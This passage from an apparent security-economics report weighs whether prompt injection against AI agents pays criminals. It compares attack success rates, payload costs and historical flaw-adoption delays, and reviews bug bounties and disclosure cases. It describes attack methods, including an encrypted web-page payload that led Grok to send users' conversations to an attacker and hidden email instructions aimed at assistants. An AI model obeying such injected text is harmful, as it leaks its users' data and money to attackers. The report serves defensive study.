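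Criminals run this kind of fraud on an industrial scale. In December 2025, Indian investigators working with the FBI broke up a call-centre network in Noida that had deceived more than 600 Americans, who had reported losses of more than $48.7 million, or roughly $80,000 each. In the invented example, victims lose $4,000 per million reads, so a payload would need about 12 billion reads to cause the same losses.

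The figures in the table are victims' losses, not criminals' profits. A few enormous cases can also raise an average, so a new fraudster can't expect to get $123,000 from a first victim. But unless the table's ranking is badly wrong, a $200 payment from an agent is less attractive than business email fraud.

Losses from infostealers are harder to identify because the FBI has no separate category for them. The FBI probably counts some of them under malware, but a person whose account has been emptied may never learn that malware copied the password months earlier.

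The formula still shows why criminals like infostealers. Almost any computer holds passwords or session cookies worth copying, so a is high. Once running, the malware doesn't have to persuade a model to do anything, so s is high too. The makers of AMOS and similar products spread the cost of development over many customers. To compete, a payload that gets agents to reveal passwords would have to produce them more cheaply than infostealers do.

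Victims reported $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025. That is about $200,000 every five minutes, as much as the highest estimate of what the Grok attacker took. But total losses mostly reflect how many criminals are at work. The Grok theft was larger than the average business email fraud, so nothing about prompt injection limits it to small sums.

### How often the attack works now

The success rate of prompt injection has fallen quickly in the best products. In August 2025, Anthropic tried 123 attacks on an early version of its browser agent. According to Willison (2025), they worked 23.6% of the time before the company added safeguards.

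Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, contains much lower figures and some much higher ones. The rates below are the share of attempts that work, except in the second row, which gives the chance that at least one of fifteen attempts works.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | How the attacker prepared | Success without injection safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
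| Gray Swan benchmark, one try | Used attacks that had worked on a range of models | 0.1% | Not tested |
| Gray Swan benchmark, fifteen tries | Same | 1.0% | Not tested |
| Operating a computer's screen | Practised on the test tasks | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Browsing | Wrote the attacks against an older Claude model | 2.64% | 0% |
| Coding, older attacker | Practised on the test tasks with older Claude models | 9.26% | 2.05% |
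| Coding, stronger attacker | Same, with longer training | 56.87% | 12.80% |

Gray Swan, a security company, runs public contests in which people try to hijack AI agents. It worked with the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies and several AI developers to build the benchmark in the first two rows, using 1,804 attacks chosen from the contests. The coding attacker, also from Gray Swan, is an automated system that gets 200 attempts at each of 40 tasks.

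In the invented example, a criminal would earn $100 from a million reads if s were 0.1%, and almost $57,000 if it were 56.87%. The choice of test therefore affects the estimate more than the difference between most models does.

The one-try benchmark and the browsing test most closely match an attack through a payload on a public web page, because the scammer gets one chance with each visiting agent and can't practise on its owner's exact set-up. Anthropic makes a similar argument about the coding results, calling them a stress test because real attackers usually don't know the target's set-up and risk detection with each retry.

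Anthropic's reasoning is sound when the target is a stranger's private agent, although the company has an interest in describing its worst number as unrealistic. The reasoning is weaker for open-source projects such as Cline, where Khan could practise on a copy of the repository.

Other companies' models did worse on the Gray Swan benchmark. Attacks on the best of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash, succeeded within fifteen tries 9.2% of the time, and most had rates between 24% and 53%. Those figures come from Anthropic's document, and the rival models may have had different safeguards switched on. A criminal can't choose which model an agent uses, so the weaker models raise the average success rate.

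OpenAI put GPT-6 Sol's robustness to indirect injection at 97.13% in October, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). If that means the model resisted 97.13% of attacks, s was about 2.9%, and earnings in the example would be roughly $2,900. OpenAI's test differed from Anthropic's, so the figure can't show which company's model is easier to attack.

Even one model's score on one benchmark can change a lot. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Claude Opus 5 an attack success rate of 2.0% after fifteen tries on Gray Swan's test, while the September system card gives 4.8% for the same model. By the time of the system card, Anthropic was reporting results for nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and it required outside testers to leave its standard safety filters on.

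A low score may also mean that the attacks were poor. The AI security company PromptArmor tests agents on long office tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio. It says its *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark with a successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor benefits from finding problems, but a single working attack would be enough to show that the model isn't immune.

#### More than one try

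An attacker can try again after a prompt injection fails. VentureBeat reported that, against an Anthropic model from February 2026 that operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and was still 57.1% with them.

Those numbers show that retrying helps less than it seems to. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would have an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The actual success rate was still below that after 200 attempts, so some tasks must have been much harder to attack than others. A thief with one particular target might face one of the hard ones, and each failed email gives the company another chance to notice.

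### What a payload costs to build and maintain

Criminals are slow to adopt new attacks on ordinary software too. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) attributes this to the cost of building an exploit, a working method of using a flaw. Most of that cost comes before the exploit earns anything, so attackers have reason to delay building one.

Allodi and colleagues predict from this that people who attack in bulk will prefer to use only one flaw in each version of a program. A second way into the same computers adds little if the first still works.

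Allodi and Massacci (2015), in *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*, tested an earlier form of the idea on records of attacks against more than a million real computers. One flaw accounted for the great majority of attacks on each software version, and an exploit lasted two years before a new one replaced it. How soon new exploits appeared depended on how often the software changed, not on how much time had passed or whether people knew about the flaw.

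A phisher whose emails still work is in a similar position. The theory suggests that they won't switch to prompt injection just because researchers have published another good demonstration, and that they would have a better reason to switch if phishing earned them less.

The theory fits prompt injection imperfectly because it assumes that an attack takes a lot of initial work. A prompt injection payload can be two sentences long, and anyone who can write a persuasive email can write one.

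Testing the payload costs more, but still not much. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If an agent reads 200,000 tokens and writes 10,000 in each test, one attempt costs $2 and 200 attempts cost $400. That is a fifth of the $2,000 in the example, so a scammer who made 200 attempts on each of five models at that price would have nothing left. Using stolen API keys would reduce the bill but not the hours of work.

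#### When the model changes

The scammer may have to repeat those tests often. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced Fable 5 on June 9. The system card for Fable 5.1 followed twelve weeks later, and Fable 5.2 came out ten weeks after that, on November 9. The model a payload was written for could be replaced twice within six months, whereas the exploits that Allodi and Massacci studied lasted two years.

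However, an old payload may still work on a new model. The testers who wrote Anthropic's browsing attacks had practised on Claude Opus 4.7, and some of their attacks still succeeded against Fable 5.1 when the safeguards were off. Gray Swan deliberately chose benchmark attacks that worked on several models. When new models come out frequently, the scammer has to check more often that a payload still works, but may not have to write a new one each time.

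An old model can also remain in use inside a new product. When Fable 5.1's safety filters detect a possibly dangerous request about hacking, they pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. In the test with the stronger coding attacker, this happened to about 64% of requests. Every successful attack was on Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to one. An outsider would have trouble predicting which model will process a payload, but a payload that works on Opus 4.8 may keep making money for criminals after Opus 4.8 is no longer the main model.

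#### When every agent is set up differently

Two companies using the same model may have quite different defences. The stronger coding attacker succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 in 19.47% of attempts when the model reasoned before acting, and in 40.30% when it didn't. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded about 91% of the time with reasoning on, but only 18% of the time once Anthropic added probes that check whatever the agent reads for injected instructions.

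Agents also differ in their tools and permissions. An instruction to send an email is useless if the agent can only read, as is an instruction to pay if the agent's owner must approve each payment. Outsiders can rarely see which of these limits an agent has.

A scammer can respond by writing payloads for many set-ups, which raises C, or by using one payload everywhere and accepting a lower s. Suppose a payload works 60% of the time on a set-up that one agent in ten has, and never works on the others. Its success rate across all agents is 6%, but a researcher who tested only the vulnerable set-up would correctly report 60%.

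### Why not try anyway, if copies are free?

Once an attacker has written a payload, copying it costs almost nothing. Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden instructions that goes to a thousand inboxes and compromises every agent that summarizes it. Spammers have always accepted tiny response rates because each additional email costs so little to send. On that reasoning, even a 0.1% success rate should be profitable.

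Prompt injection might well be profitable. If 0.1% of readers can pay, the scammer in the invented example earns $100 per million reads, which is more than it costs to paste some text into a page. But the scammer also has to attract readers, most of whom can't pay. The operator of the fake Python page, for example, had to build a whole site to attract coding agents.

Copies also tend to fail together. An email provider that learns to recognize the hidden text can block every copy, and a change to one popular product can also stop them all. But a payload that gets past the defences of a widely used assistant could work on many people before anyone stops it, so an average rate may come from many worthless campaigns and one very profitable one. A patient criminal might be willing to gamble on getting the profitable one.

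A criminal with a million email addresses can use them for phishing and prompt injection at once, so the opportunity cost is small even though phishing could earn far more. The same email can contain a fake invoice for the person and hidden instructions for the person's AI assistant. The criminal has already paid for the addresses and servers, so the instructions only have to bring in enough to justify the small effort of adding them.

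Even then, adding the payload could reduce the phisher's income, because spam filters can look for hidden text. With the numbers used earlier, phishing earns $56,500 per million emails and the payload would add at most $2,000, or about 3.5%. If the hidden text caused filters to stop an extra 4% of the emails, the phisher would lose $2,260 and be slightly worse off overall.

A scam web page doesn't have to get through a spam filter, so the extra payload is more likely to be worthwhile there. Several of the criminal payloads on the open web are of this type. The advertisement for military glasses and the fake DeBank, for example, could cheat human visitors without help from an AI system. Ease of copying is a good explanation for payloads like these, because something that takes so little effort to add can be worth planting even if it hardly ever works.

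Whether prompt injection is worth the effort also depends on the criminal's other options. A gang that makes $61,500 from an average business email fraud has no reason to spend a month on a scheme worth $2,000, but a beginner with no stolen passwords, money launderer or call centre might. The ten linked sites asking for $3 or $45 look more like the work of a beginner.

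## How long earlier software flaws took to reach mass criminal use

Criminals can take years to adopt an attack even when it is profitable. If prompt injection is following the same pattern as older flaws, the small number of thefts so far may only mean that criminals have not yet had time to adopt it.

The delay for an older flaw is the time between its first public description and its first documented mass use by criminals. The second date is often debatable, and the delay can appear longer than it was because criminals may have used a flaw for years before anyone recorded it.

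### SQL injection

In *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities*, published in the hacker magazine Phrack on Christmas Day 1998, the researcher rain.forest.puppy described SQL injection. eWeek's *An Unpleasant Anniversary* (2009) calls this the first known public mention. Just over a year later, the same researcher published *How I hacked PacketStorm* (2000), which describes using the technique on a security website. As with prompt injection, researchers demonstrated the flaw early.

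In September 2004, a hacker used SQL injection to install programs at CardSystems Solutions, which handled card payments for about 119,000 merchants. The programs sent card data out of the company every four days, according to the US Federal Trade Commission's complaint, *In the Matter of CardSystems Solutions, Inc* (2006). The hacker got data from tens of millions of cards, and in early 2005 banks began finding several million dollars of purchases made with counterfeit copies. According to the complaint, the company hadn't used simple, cheap defences that were available.

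From October 2006, a group that included Albert Gonzalez of Miami used SQL injection against the payment processor Heartland, 7-Eleven and other companies. The Department of Justice's *Alleged International Hacker Indicted for Massive Attack on U.S. Retail and Banking Networks* reports the theft of more than 130 million card numbers. A related prosecution covered 160 million, but the victims overlap, so the two figures shouldn't be added. Gonzalez was also charged over 40 million card numbers taken from other retailers, in what prosecutors described as a different pattern of hacking.

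The group could sell what it stole. According to the Department of Justice's *Two Russian Nationals Sentenced to Prison for Massive Data Breach Conspiracy*, some members broke into networks, another searched them for valuable data, another supplied anonymous web hosting and another handled sales. Wholesalers paid about $10 for the data from an American card, $15 for a Canadian one and $50 for a European one. The final buyers copied the data onto blank cards and used them at cash machines or in shops, so the hackers didn't have to know how to spend a stolen card.

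These thefts hit a limited number of large companies. Mass attacks on ordinary websites came in 2008. In January, *Mass exploits with SQL Injection* (Zdrnja, 2008) described an automated program that had already altered thousands of sites. Asprox, a botnet (a network of infected computers under a criminal's control), had previously sent phishing emails. In May, the malware researcher Stewart (2008) saw its operators send the infected computers a new tool that searched Google for web pages of a certain type and attacked the sites it found.

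Estimates of the damage vary. Provos, in *SQL Injection Redux*, reported that in July 2008 Google found more than 800,000 web addresses carrying malware downloads because of SQL injection, mostly the work of Asprox, though one site can have many addresses. eWeek's *SQL Attacks* (2009) repeats an estimate of over half a million sites for all of 2008. Folkerts (2009), in *Incident Handlers Guide to SQL Injection Worms*, complained of grossly exaggerated news reports but put the number of compromised sites at many hundreds of thousands.

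Tom Cross, a research manager at IBM, told eWeek that criminals had learned to make money from SQL injection on a broad scale only in the previous year or year and a half. IBM saw 5,000 SQL injection events a day in May 2008 and 600,000 a day in the summer of 2009.

The delay was almost six years to the CardSystems theft and about nine to the mass attacks. The earlier thefts were worthwhile because there was a market for stolen cards. Automated tools later made the mass attacks possible. The attackers of 2008 had also found a way to profit from any site with visitors, even if it held nothing worth stealing. They planted code that sent visitors to an exploit kit, a package of ready-made attacks on the visitor's own computer.

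### Buffer overflows

A buffer overflow happens when a program copies more data into a space in memory than the space can hold. The excess spills into neighbouring memory, and an attacker can use it to make the program run the attacker's code. James P. Anderson described the problem in a report for the US Air Force in 1972.

In November 1988, graduate student Robert Tappan Morris released a worm, a program that spreads by itself. One way it entered other computers was through a buffer overflow. It disrupted thousands of machines but made no money. Code Red in 2001 and SQL Slammer in 2003 also used buffer overflows and spread much more widely, but neither had an obvious profit. *Cybercrime 2.0*, an article by Google researchers, contrasts worms like these with the financially motivated web crime that came later.

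In about 2004, criminals began using buffer overflows in Windows on a mass scale for profit, building botnets that they could rent out or use for spam. They found vulnerable computers by automatic scanning, and their income came from spammers.

Mass criminal use came 32 years after Anderson's report but only 16 years after the Morris worm. The longer figure isn't very informative, because in 1972 there were hardly any computers that a criminal could attack remotely. Measuring prompt injection's delay from 2022 has the same problem to a lesser degree, since few AI agents could spend money then.

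### Cross-site scripting

In cross-site scripting, a website displays text from an attacker without making it safe, and visitors' browsers run the text as code. CERT, a security team at Carnegie Mellon University, published a warning about it in February 2000. In October 2005, Samy Kamkar used it for a prank rather than theft, adding himself as a friend on more than a million MySpace profiles in under a day.

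Mass criminal use of cross-site scripting has no clear start date. In 2008, attackers used SQL injection to plant code that ran in visitors' browsers, much as cross-site scripting does. Using 2008 as the start date for both flaws would therefore count the same crime wave twice.

Criminals have used cross-site scripting to make phishing pages more convincing and to take over accounts, often as one step in a longer attack. Prompt injection could likewise become useful to many criminals without causing a crime wave of its own.

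### Extortion by encryption

Criminals use ransomware to encrypt a victim's files and then demand payment for the key. Ransomware is a criminal technique rather than a software flaw, but its history shows how much a payment method can matter.

In 1989, someone mailed infected floppy disks to thousands of people and asked them to send $189 to a post office box in Panama. In 1996, Adam Young and Moti Yung described a more sophisticated attack, in which a virus would encrypt files with a public key. Only the attacker would have the key to unlock them, so victims couldn't recover their files by taking the virus apart.

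Ransomware became a mass business after CryptoLocker appeared in September 2013, 17 years after Young and Yung's paper. CryptoLocker's operators reached victims through an existing botnet and took payment in Bitcoin or prepaid vouchers, which were harder to trace than bank transfers. Bitcoin had been available since 2009, so the payment method alone didn't end the delay.

| Technique | First public description | Mass criminal use | Delay | What ended the delay |
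|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | December 1998 | Card thefts from 2004, mass website attacks in 2008 | Almost 6 or about 9 years | A market for stolen cards, then automated tools |
| Buffer overflow | 1972 | About 2004 | About 32 years | Automatic scanning and income from botnets |
| Cross-site scripting | February 2000 | No clear date | Unknown | Unknown |
| Extortion by encryption | 1996 | From September 2013 | 17 years | Payments that were hard to trace, and botnets to reach victims |

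### Attacks within days of disclosure

Criminals now start using individual flaws much faster. The security company Rapid7 tracked 43 serious flaws that attackers began exploiting in the third quarter of 2026. Pogorelec (2026) reports an average of three days between disclosure and attack in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*.

CrowdStrike studied exploited flaws for which someone had published proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates how an attack works. The fastest attack came after 35 minutes (Cerrudo, *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds*, 2026). CrowdSec, a security company that collects attack reports from 500,000 servers, found a similar pattern (*What 500,000 servers saw*, 2026).

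Other measurements look very different. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found a median delay of 80 days in data from the security company VulnCheck. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that attacks in 2025 began an average of seven days before a patch was available. Google, which produced that estimate, put the 2018 figure at 63 days after the patch.

| Source | What it counted | Time to exploitation |
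|---|---|---|
| Cerrudo, on CrowdStrike | Exploited flaws with public proof-of-concept code | 91% within 48 hours |
| Pogorelec, on Rapid7 | 43 serious flaws, third quarter of 2026 | 71% within a week |
| CrowdSec | 332 exploited flaws, late 2024 to mid-2026 | 36% within a day, 63% within a week, 85% within 30 days |
| Garrity, on VulnCheck | 495 flaws first seen exploited in the first half of 2026 | 23% by the day of publication, with a median of 80 days |
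| Kutscher, on Google | Flaws exploited in 2025 | Average of minus 7 days |

Much of the disagreement arises because the organizations counted different flaws. VulnCheck included old flaws that attackers were using for the first time, which raises its median. Google's average can fall below zero because it includes zero-days, flaws that attackers use before the vendor has a fix.

The size of the long-term fall in time to exploitation is also uncertain. The website Zero Day Clock shows it dropping from 2.3 years to 1.6 days in eight years. Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, objects that few people recorded exploitation in 2018, when the chart begins. The site also relies on the date a flaw entered the CVE system, the public catalogue that numbers flaws. That date can be years after disclosure. For example, a flaw in the email program Sendmail became public in 1983 but has a 1999 number.

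Jericho works on a competing database, which listed 89 zero-days for 2024, while the clock listed 320. But the objection to the dates doesn't depend on which database is better. The recent figures are good evidence that attackers can act within days, but weaker evidence of how much faster attackers have become.

### Most published flaws are never used

Those times leave out the great majority of flaws, which nobody exploited. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google's researchers found attackers had used only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in the first eight months of 2026.

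Garrity gives 1.4% for the first half of the year. That figure is the number of newly exploited flaws, including those published earlier, divided by the number of new flaws published. Google's figure will probably rise, because attackers had hardly any time to exploit a flaw published in August before the count ended.

Monthly disclosures more than doubled between January and August 2026, from 5,045 to 10,740, so the share of flaws that criminals exploit can fall even while the number they exploit grows. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. In VulnCheck's data, about 200 flaws were attacked within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, roughly the same as in earlier periods despite the rise in disclosures.

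### Which history fits prompt injection?

Prompt injection is a class of flaw, but the modern statistics cover individual flaws such as EchoLeak. The older histories are a better comparison because they cover a whole class of flaw across many products and fixes.

Of the four flaws, SQL injection is the most similar to prompt injection, and officials have also noted the similarity in their warnings. Programmers had a reliable fix for SQL injection, but criminals still found hundreds of thousands of sites that hadn't applied it. Prompt injection has no such fix, so it is less likely to disappear before criminals learn to use it.

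The delay will probably be shorter this time, partly because criminals already have a market for stolen data and payment methods that are hard to trace. Specialists who break into companies often pass their access to other criminals, such as ransomware groups. Kutscher reports that the median time for this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in.

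AI may also speed up exploitation. Google's researchers think attackers may be using it to study patches and proof-of-concept code. But only 8% of the threat reports Rapid7 tracked showed AI playing an operational role, and humans still chose the targets in the documented cases.

Criminals have also been quick to attack AI products by other means. VulnCheck recorded 28 newly exploited flaws in AI systems in the first half of 2026. In attacks on LangFlow, a tool for building AI agents, intruders used software flaws to get in, then stole credentials and installed programs that mine cryptocurrency. Google's researchers mention prompt injection as one way of attacking such tools, alongside specially written workflow files, but Markovic's article gives no separate count of prompt injection attacks. Lack of interest in AI systems therefore doesn't explain well why criminals have used prompt injection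 so much less than researchers have demonstrated it. An ordinary flaw that lets an attacker run code is more dependable than an injected prompt that a model may ignore.

Criminals still lack an equivalent of the Asprox tool for prompt injection. A website often responds to a badly formed database command with an error, so an automated program can tell which sites are vulnerable. A failed prompt injection usually produces no such signal. Criminals also still lack a method that can make money from almost any agent, as exploit kits did from almost any website.

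Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, so it was a little over four years old in December 2026. SQL injection reached that age in early 2003, about a year and a half before the CardSystems theft. On the same timetable, a theft comparable to CardSystems would come in mid-2028 and mass attacks in the autumn of 2031. These dates only illustrate the possible delay, since the other flaws took much longer and today's criminals are better equipped. Still, four years without major criminal use would not have been unusual for a flaw that criminals later used routinely.

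### The flaws that nobody remembers

The comparison includes SQL injection, buffer overflows and ransomware because criminals eventually used them on a large scale. Since it covers only cases that reached mass criminal use, it can show how long that took but not how likely it was.

Other attacks have impressed researchers without becoming common crimes. In January 2018, researchers revealed Spectre, a family of flaws in the way most modern processors predict which instructions they will need next. Like prompt injection, Spectre affected products from many companies, had no single complete fix and led to a series of new demonstrations. It did not lead to widespread theft, because an attacker usually has to be running code on the victim's computer already, and an attacker who can do that has easier ways to steal passwords.

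In 2011, researchers demonstrated "juice jacking", in which a public charging socket steals data from a phone. Public agencies have warned travellers about it for years, but well-documented victims are very hard to find.

A fairer comparison would count how many of the attack classes that researchers described in a given year, such as 2000, were in common criminal use ten years later. The share of individual flaws that are exploited, around 1%, can't replace that count because many of those flaws are minor or affect obscure products, while prompt injection affects most major AI products.

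Prompt injection has also gone further in criminal use than juice jacking, because the theft from Grok's wallet had a real victim and a known loss. But one theft doesn't make it a regular criminal method, and Spectre shows that criminals can leave a widespread flaw alone for as long as they have easier methods.

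## How far disclosure, bug bounties and patches hold attacks back

Criminals may have stolen little through prompt injection because researchers and vendors keep finding and fixing the flaws first. Many skilled people look for these flaws, and vendors pay them bug bounties for reporting them. A few companies run most of the AI systems that people use, so when one of them fixes a flaw on its servers, all its users are protected at once. If this is true, criminals have only a short time to use any one flaw.

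### EchoLeak from report to fix

EchoLeak, the emailed attack that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak company data, largely fits this argument. Aim Labs found the flaw and told Microsoft in January 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and Information Security Buzz notes that users didn't have to do anything. Aim Labs published the details on June 11. This process is called coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher tells the vendor privately and publishes only after a fix or a deadline.

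Judging by the months alone, the fix for EchoLeak took between 90 and 150 days, and details were published 11 to 41 days after the fix, so a criminal who read about the flaw in June was too late to use it.

Copilot remained vulnerable in the months before the fix, and secrecy protects users only until someone else finds the same flaw. But publishing in January would probably have been much worse, because attackers often start using ordinary software flaws within days of disclosure.

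### How many people are looking

Google paid more than $17 million in bounties across all its products in 2025, a company record, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. At an invitation-only hacking event on AI in Tokyo that April, researchers submitted more than 70 reports and earned over $400,000, or roughly $5,700 per report. Google paid 747 researchers during the year, and its new AI bounty program paid out $350,000, according to TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025*. That is only about 2% of the total, but the program didn't open until October.

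Much of the search for vulnerabilities doesn't depend on bounties. Many demonstrations, including EchoLeak, come from security companies, for which a well-publicized attack is good advertising whatever the vendor pays.

Willison's *The Summer of Johann* lists ten AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, in which Johann Rehberger had disclosed flaws by mid-August 2025. That is a remarkable number for one person. It supports the claim that skilled people are looking for flaws, but casts doubt on the idea that they are leaving few for criminals to find. If one researcher can find flaws in ten products, a criminal who loses one of them to a patch can probably find another.

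### What the bounties cover

Vendors pay for some prompt injections and not others, mostly according to what the attack does to a victim.

| Program | What qualifies | What it excludes | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety | Attacker's text that hijacks a victim's agent and causes a harmful action or data leak, at least 50% of the time | Jailbreaks | Up to $7,500 |
| OpenAI, security | Security flaws in products such as ChatGPT and Codex | Abuse and safety risks that aren't security flaws, which go to the safety program | Up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses |
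| Google, AI products | Attacks that change a victim's account or data, or leak sensitive information | Prompt injections and jailbreaks that affect only the model's content | Up to $20,000 for changes and $15,000 for leaks, before any bonuses |
| Microsoft, Copilot | Flaws that affect someone other than the attacker | Injections that affect only the attacker, and flaws already publicly known | Up to $30,000 if critical, $5,000 if moderate |
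| Anthropic | Security flaws reported in enough detail to reproduce | Reports that lack that detail | $100 in one known case of an agent hijack |

OpenAI (2026) introduced its safety program in March, and it pays up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. The company's separate security program pays much more. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that OpenAI increased those rewards in November but doesn't mention prompt injection. OpenAI's staff can move a report from one program to the other, so an injection as serious as EchoLeak might qualify for the higher rewards, but a researcher deciding whether to spend a month on one can't count on that.

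Google's AI bug bounty program evidently pays for prompt injections that do damage, but not for those that only make Gemini write something odd. That would explain why news reports of its terms seem to contradict each other. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injection as out of scope, while heise online's *AI bug bounty programme pays up to 30,000 US dollars per bug* reports that Google pays for injections that the victim can't see and that change the victim's account. The $30,000 maximum in heise online's title probably includes bonuses.

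OpenAI's rule that a reported attack must work at least 50% of the time spares its staff from checking flukes, but it also excludes attacks that a criminal could use. An emailed payload that worked on one agent in five would not qualify, yet a thief who reached 1,000 suitable agents with it would succeed about 200 times. Microsoft may also pay nothing for a new variant of a flaw that it is already working to prevent more broadly, even though a thief could use the variant until that work was finished.

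The researcher Aonan Guan showed that prompt injection could make coding tools from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's GitHub leak API keys and other secrets. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, Anthropic paid a bounty of $100, GitHub paid $500 and Google paid an undisclosed amount.

#### Programs under strain

AI has also made it easy to write plausible reports of flaws that don't exist. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) describes how GitHub split its program into a public and a private scheme in July 2026 after a flood of such reports. Google suspended its bounties for open-source software for the same reason, according to *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026). Google's AI bounty program remains open, but false reports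 take time to review, and real ones may wait longer for an answer.

### Would crime pay more?

The $7,500 maximum in OpenAI's safety program is more than most scammers could expect to make from a payload on a web page. In the invented example used earlier, a hidden request for $200 earned $2,000 per million reads. At that rate, matching OpenAI's maximum would take 3.75 million reads, and matching Google's $20,000 would take 10 million. A bounty hunter also doesn't have to launder the money or risk prison.

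Attacks on chosen targets could pay better than bounties. The thief who emptied Grok's wallet kept between $18,000 and $40,000, similar to the top payments from Google and Microsoft. An average business email fraud earns a criminal about $61,500 if half the money isn't recovered, twice Microsoft's maximum. Some of the ransom demands in Anthropic's data-extortion case exceeded $500,000. The victims may not have paid, and EchoLeak would have given an extortionist only scraps of text, but a single payment of that size would be worth more than sixteen of Microsoft's largest Copilot bounties. A thief can also keep using a flaw until somebody fixes it, while a vendor pays for it only once.

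A bounty can pay less than crime and still work, however, because most researchers wouldn't rob anyone for $40,000. It works if it gets one of them to find the flaw before a thief does. The $100 payment is a problem mainly because an honest researcher might decide that the next flaw isn't worth looking for. Guan's attack could steal the kind of credentials that criminals already buy and sell.

### Eleven weeks with an open flaw in Grok

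A vendor can send a fix to everyone at once, but only after making it. On June 3, 2026, the security company Adversa AI told xAI, which makes Grok, about a way to steal users' conversations. The company's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) describes an attack that begins when someone asks Grok to summarize a web page. The page contains encrypted instructions, along with the key and directions for decrypting them. The encryption hides the instructions from a safety filter that scans the page.

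Grok decrypts the text with its tool for running code, then tends to trust the result as its own output, although the attacker wrote it. The decrypted instructions lead Grok to open a web address containing the user's name, rough location, subscription tier and messages from the conversation, which sends them all to the attacker without any warning to the user.

xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix. Adversa AI wrote again on August 4 and August 10 and got no reply. The attack still worked on August 19, and the company published its account the next day without the working payloads. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) confirmed that Grok was still leaking data when the article appeared.

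On August 19, 77 days after the report, the flaw was still open. Microsoft took longer to fix EchoLeak, at 90 days or more, but Aim Labs waited for the fix before publishing, so Copilot's users never faced a public description of an attack that still worked. Grok's users did, because Adversa AI published before a fix, after two of its messages went unanswered.

xAI had left a leak open before. Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, a post on Rehberger's blog, describes a 2024 attack that exposed chat messages and the user's IP address, which identifies an internet connection. The original version stopped working after a few weeks, possibly by accident. Rehberger found a way around the change, and three volunteers confirmed that it worked on the first try. xAI closed the report, claiming that the flaw had no practical impact, and the attack continued to work.

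Adversa AI had used the same encryption trick to jailbreak Gemini, but didn't tell Google because Google's disclosure program didn't cover jailbreaks. By August the trick still succeeded much less often. Adversa AI couldn't tell whether Google had changed its filters, its model or both. Routine updates may stop some attacks that nobody has disclosed, which makes it harder to judge how much bug bounties contribute.

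### What a patch leaves open

Most patches for prompt injection block one way of getting a payload in or data out. They don't stop the model from treating content as instructions. Microsoft's fix stopped the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, but fifteen months later, in August 2026, Ars Technica reported a new attack that made Copilot leak a password from a user's inbox.

Patching one company's product doesn't remove the same weakness from another's. Less than two months after Aim Labs published EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot, Rehberger described an attack on ChatGPT that also sent data through an approved address. ChatGPT would load images from part of Microsoft's cloud storage, where anyone could open an account and read a log of the requests to it.

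Such patches still make more work for attackers. EchoLeak needed five steps to work, and a thief who loses one to a patch must find and test a replacement. A researcher can publish a replacement and move on, but a thief has to keep a whole scheme running. Patches may therefore discourage criminals more than the steady flow of new demonstrations suggests.

### Agents that people run themselves

Central patching works for Copilot and ChatGPT because the vendor runs the software. A coding agent or an assistant such as OpenClaw runs on its owner's computer, often with a model that a company hosts elsewhere. The company can improve the model quickly, but it can't always replace the program that decides which files the agent reads and which commands it may run.

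The tools that Guan attacked work inside GitHub Actions, a service that runs automatic jobs on a project's code, and a project can keep using an old version of a tool indefinitely. The Next Web reports that none of the three vendors published a security advisory or requested a CVE number, leaving people on older versions unaware of the risk. Companies often use CVE numbers to find out which of their programs need updating, so a fix without one may never reach the people who have to install it themselves.

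Some damage can also outlast an update. If an attacker has already planted a false memory in an assistant, the memory remains after the flaw is patched, until someone finds and deletes it.

The premise that a few companies run most of the systems is much truer of chatbots than of agents. The first known theft went through Bankrbot, a small company's trading bot, and the break-in at Cline affected software that programmers install themselves. Large vendors' bounty programs would have done little to prevent either. This could mean that patches at the large vendors are working, or that attackers went where they found money and rights to publish software, and would have done so even if nobody had patched ChatGPT.

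### What publication gives to attackers and defenders

A published demonstration saves a criminal much of the research. Adversa AI withheld its payloads for this reason, but a capable attacker can still learn what to try from its description. The attacker at Cline seems to have learned from Adnan Khan's test and may have used a tool Khan had released.

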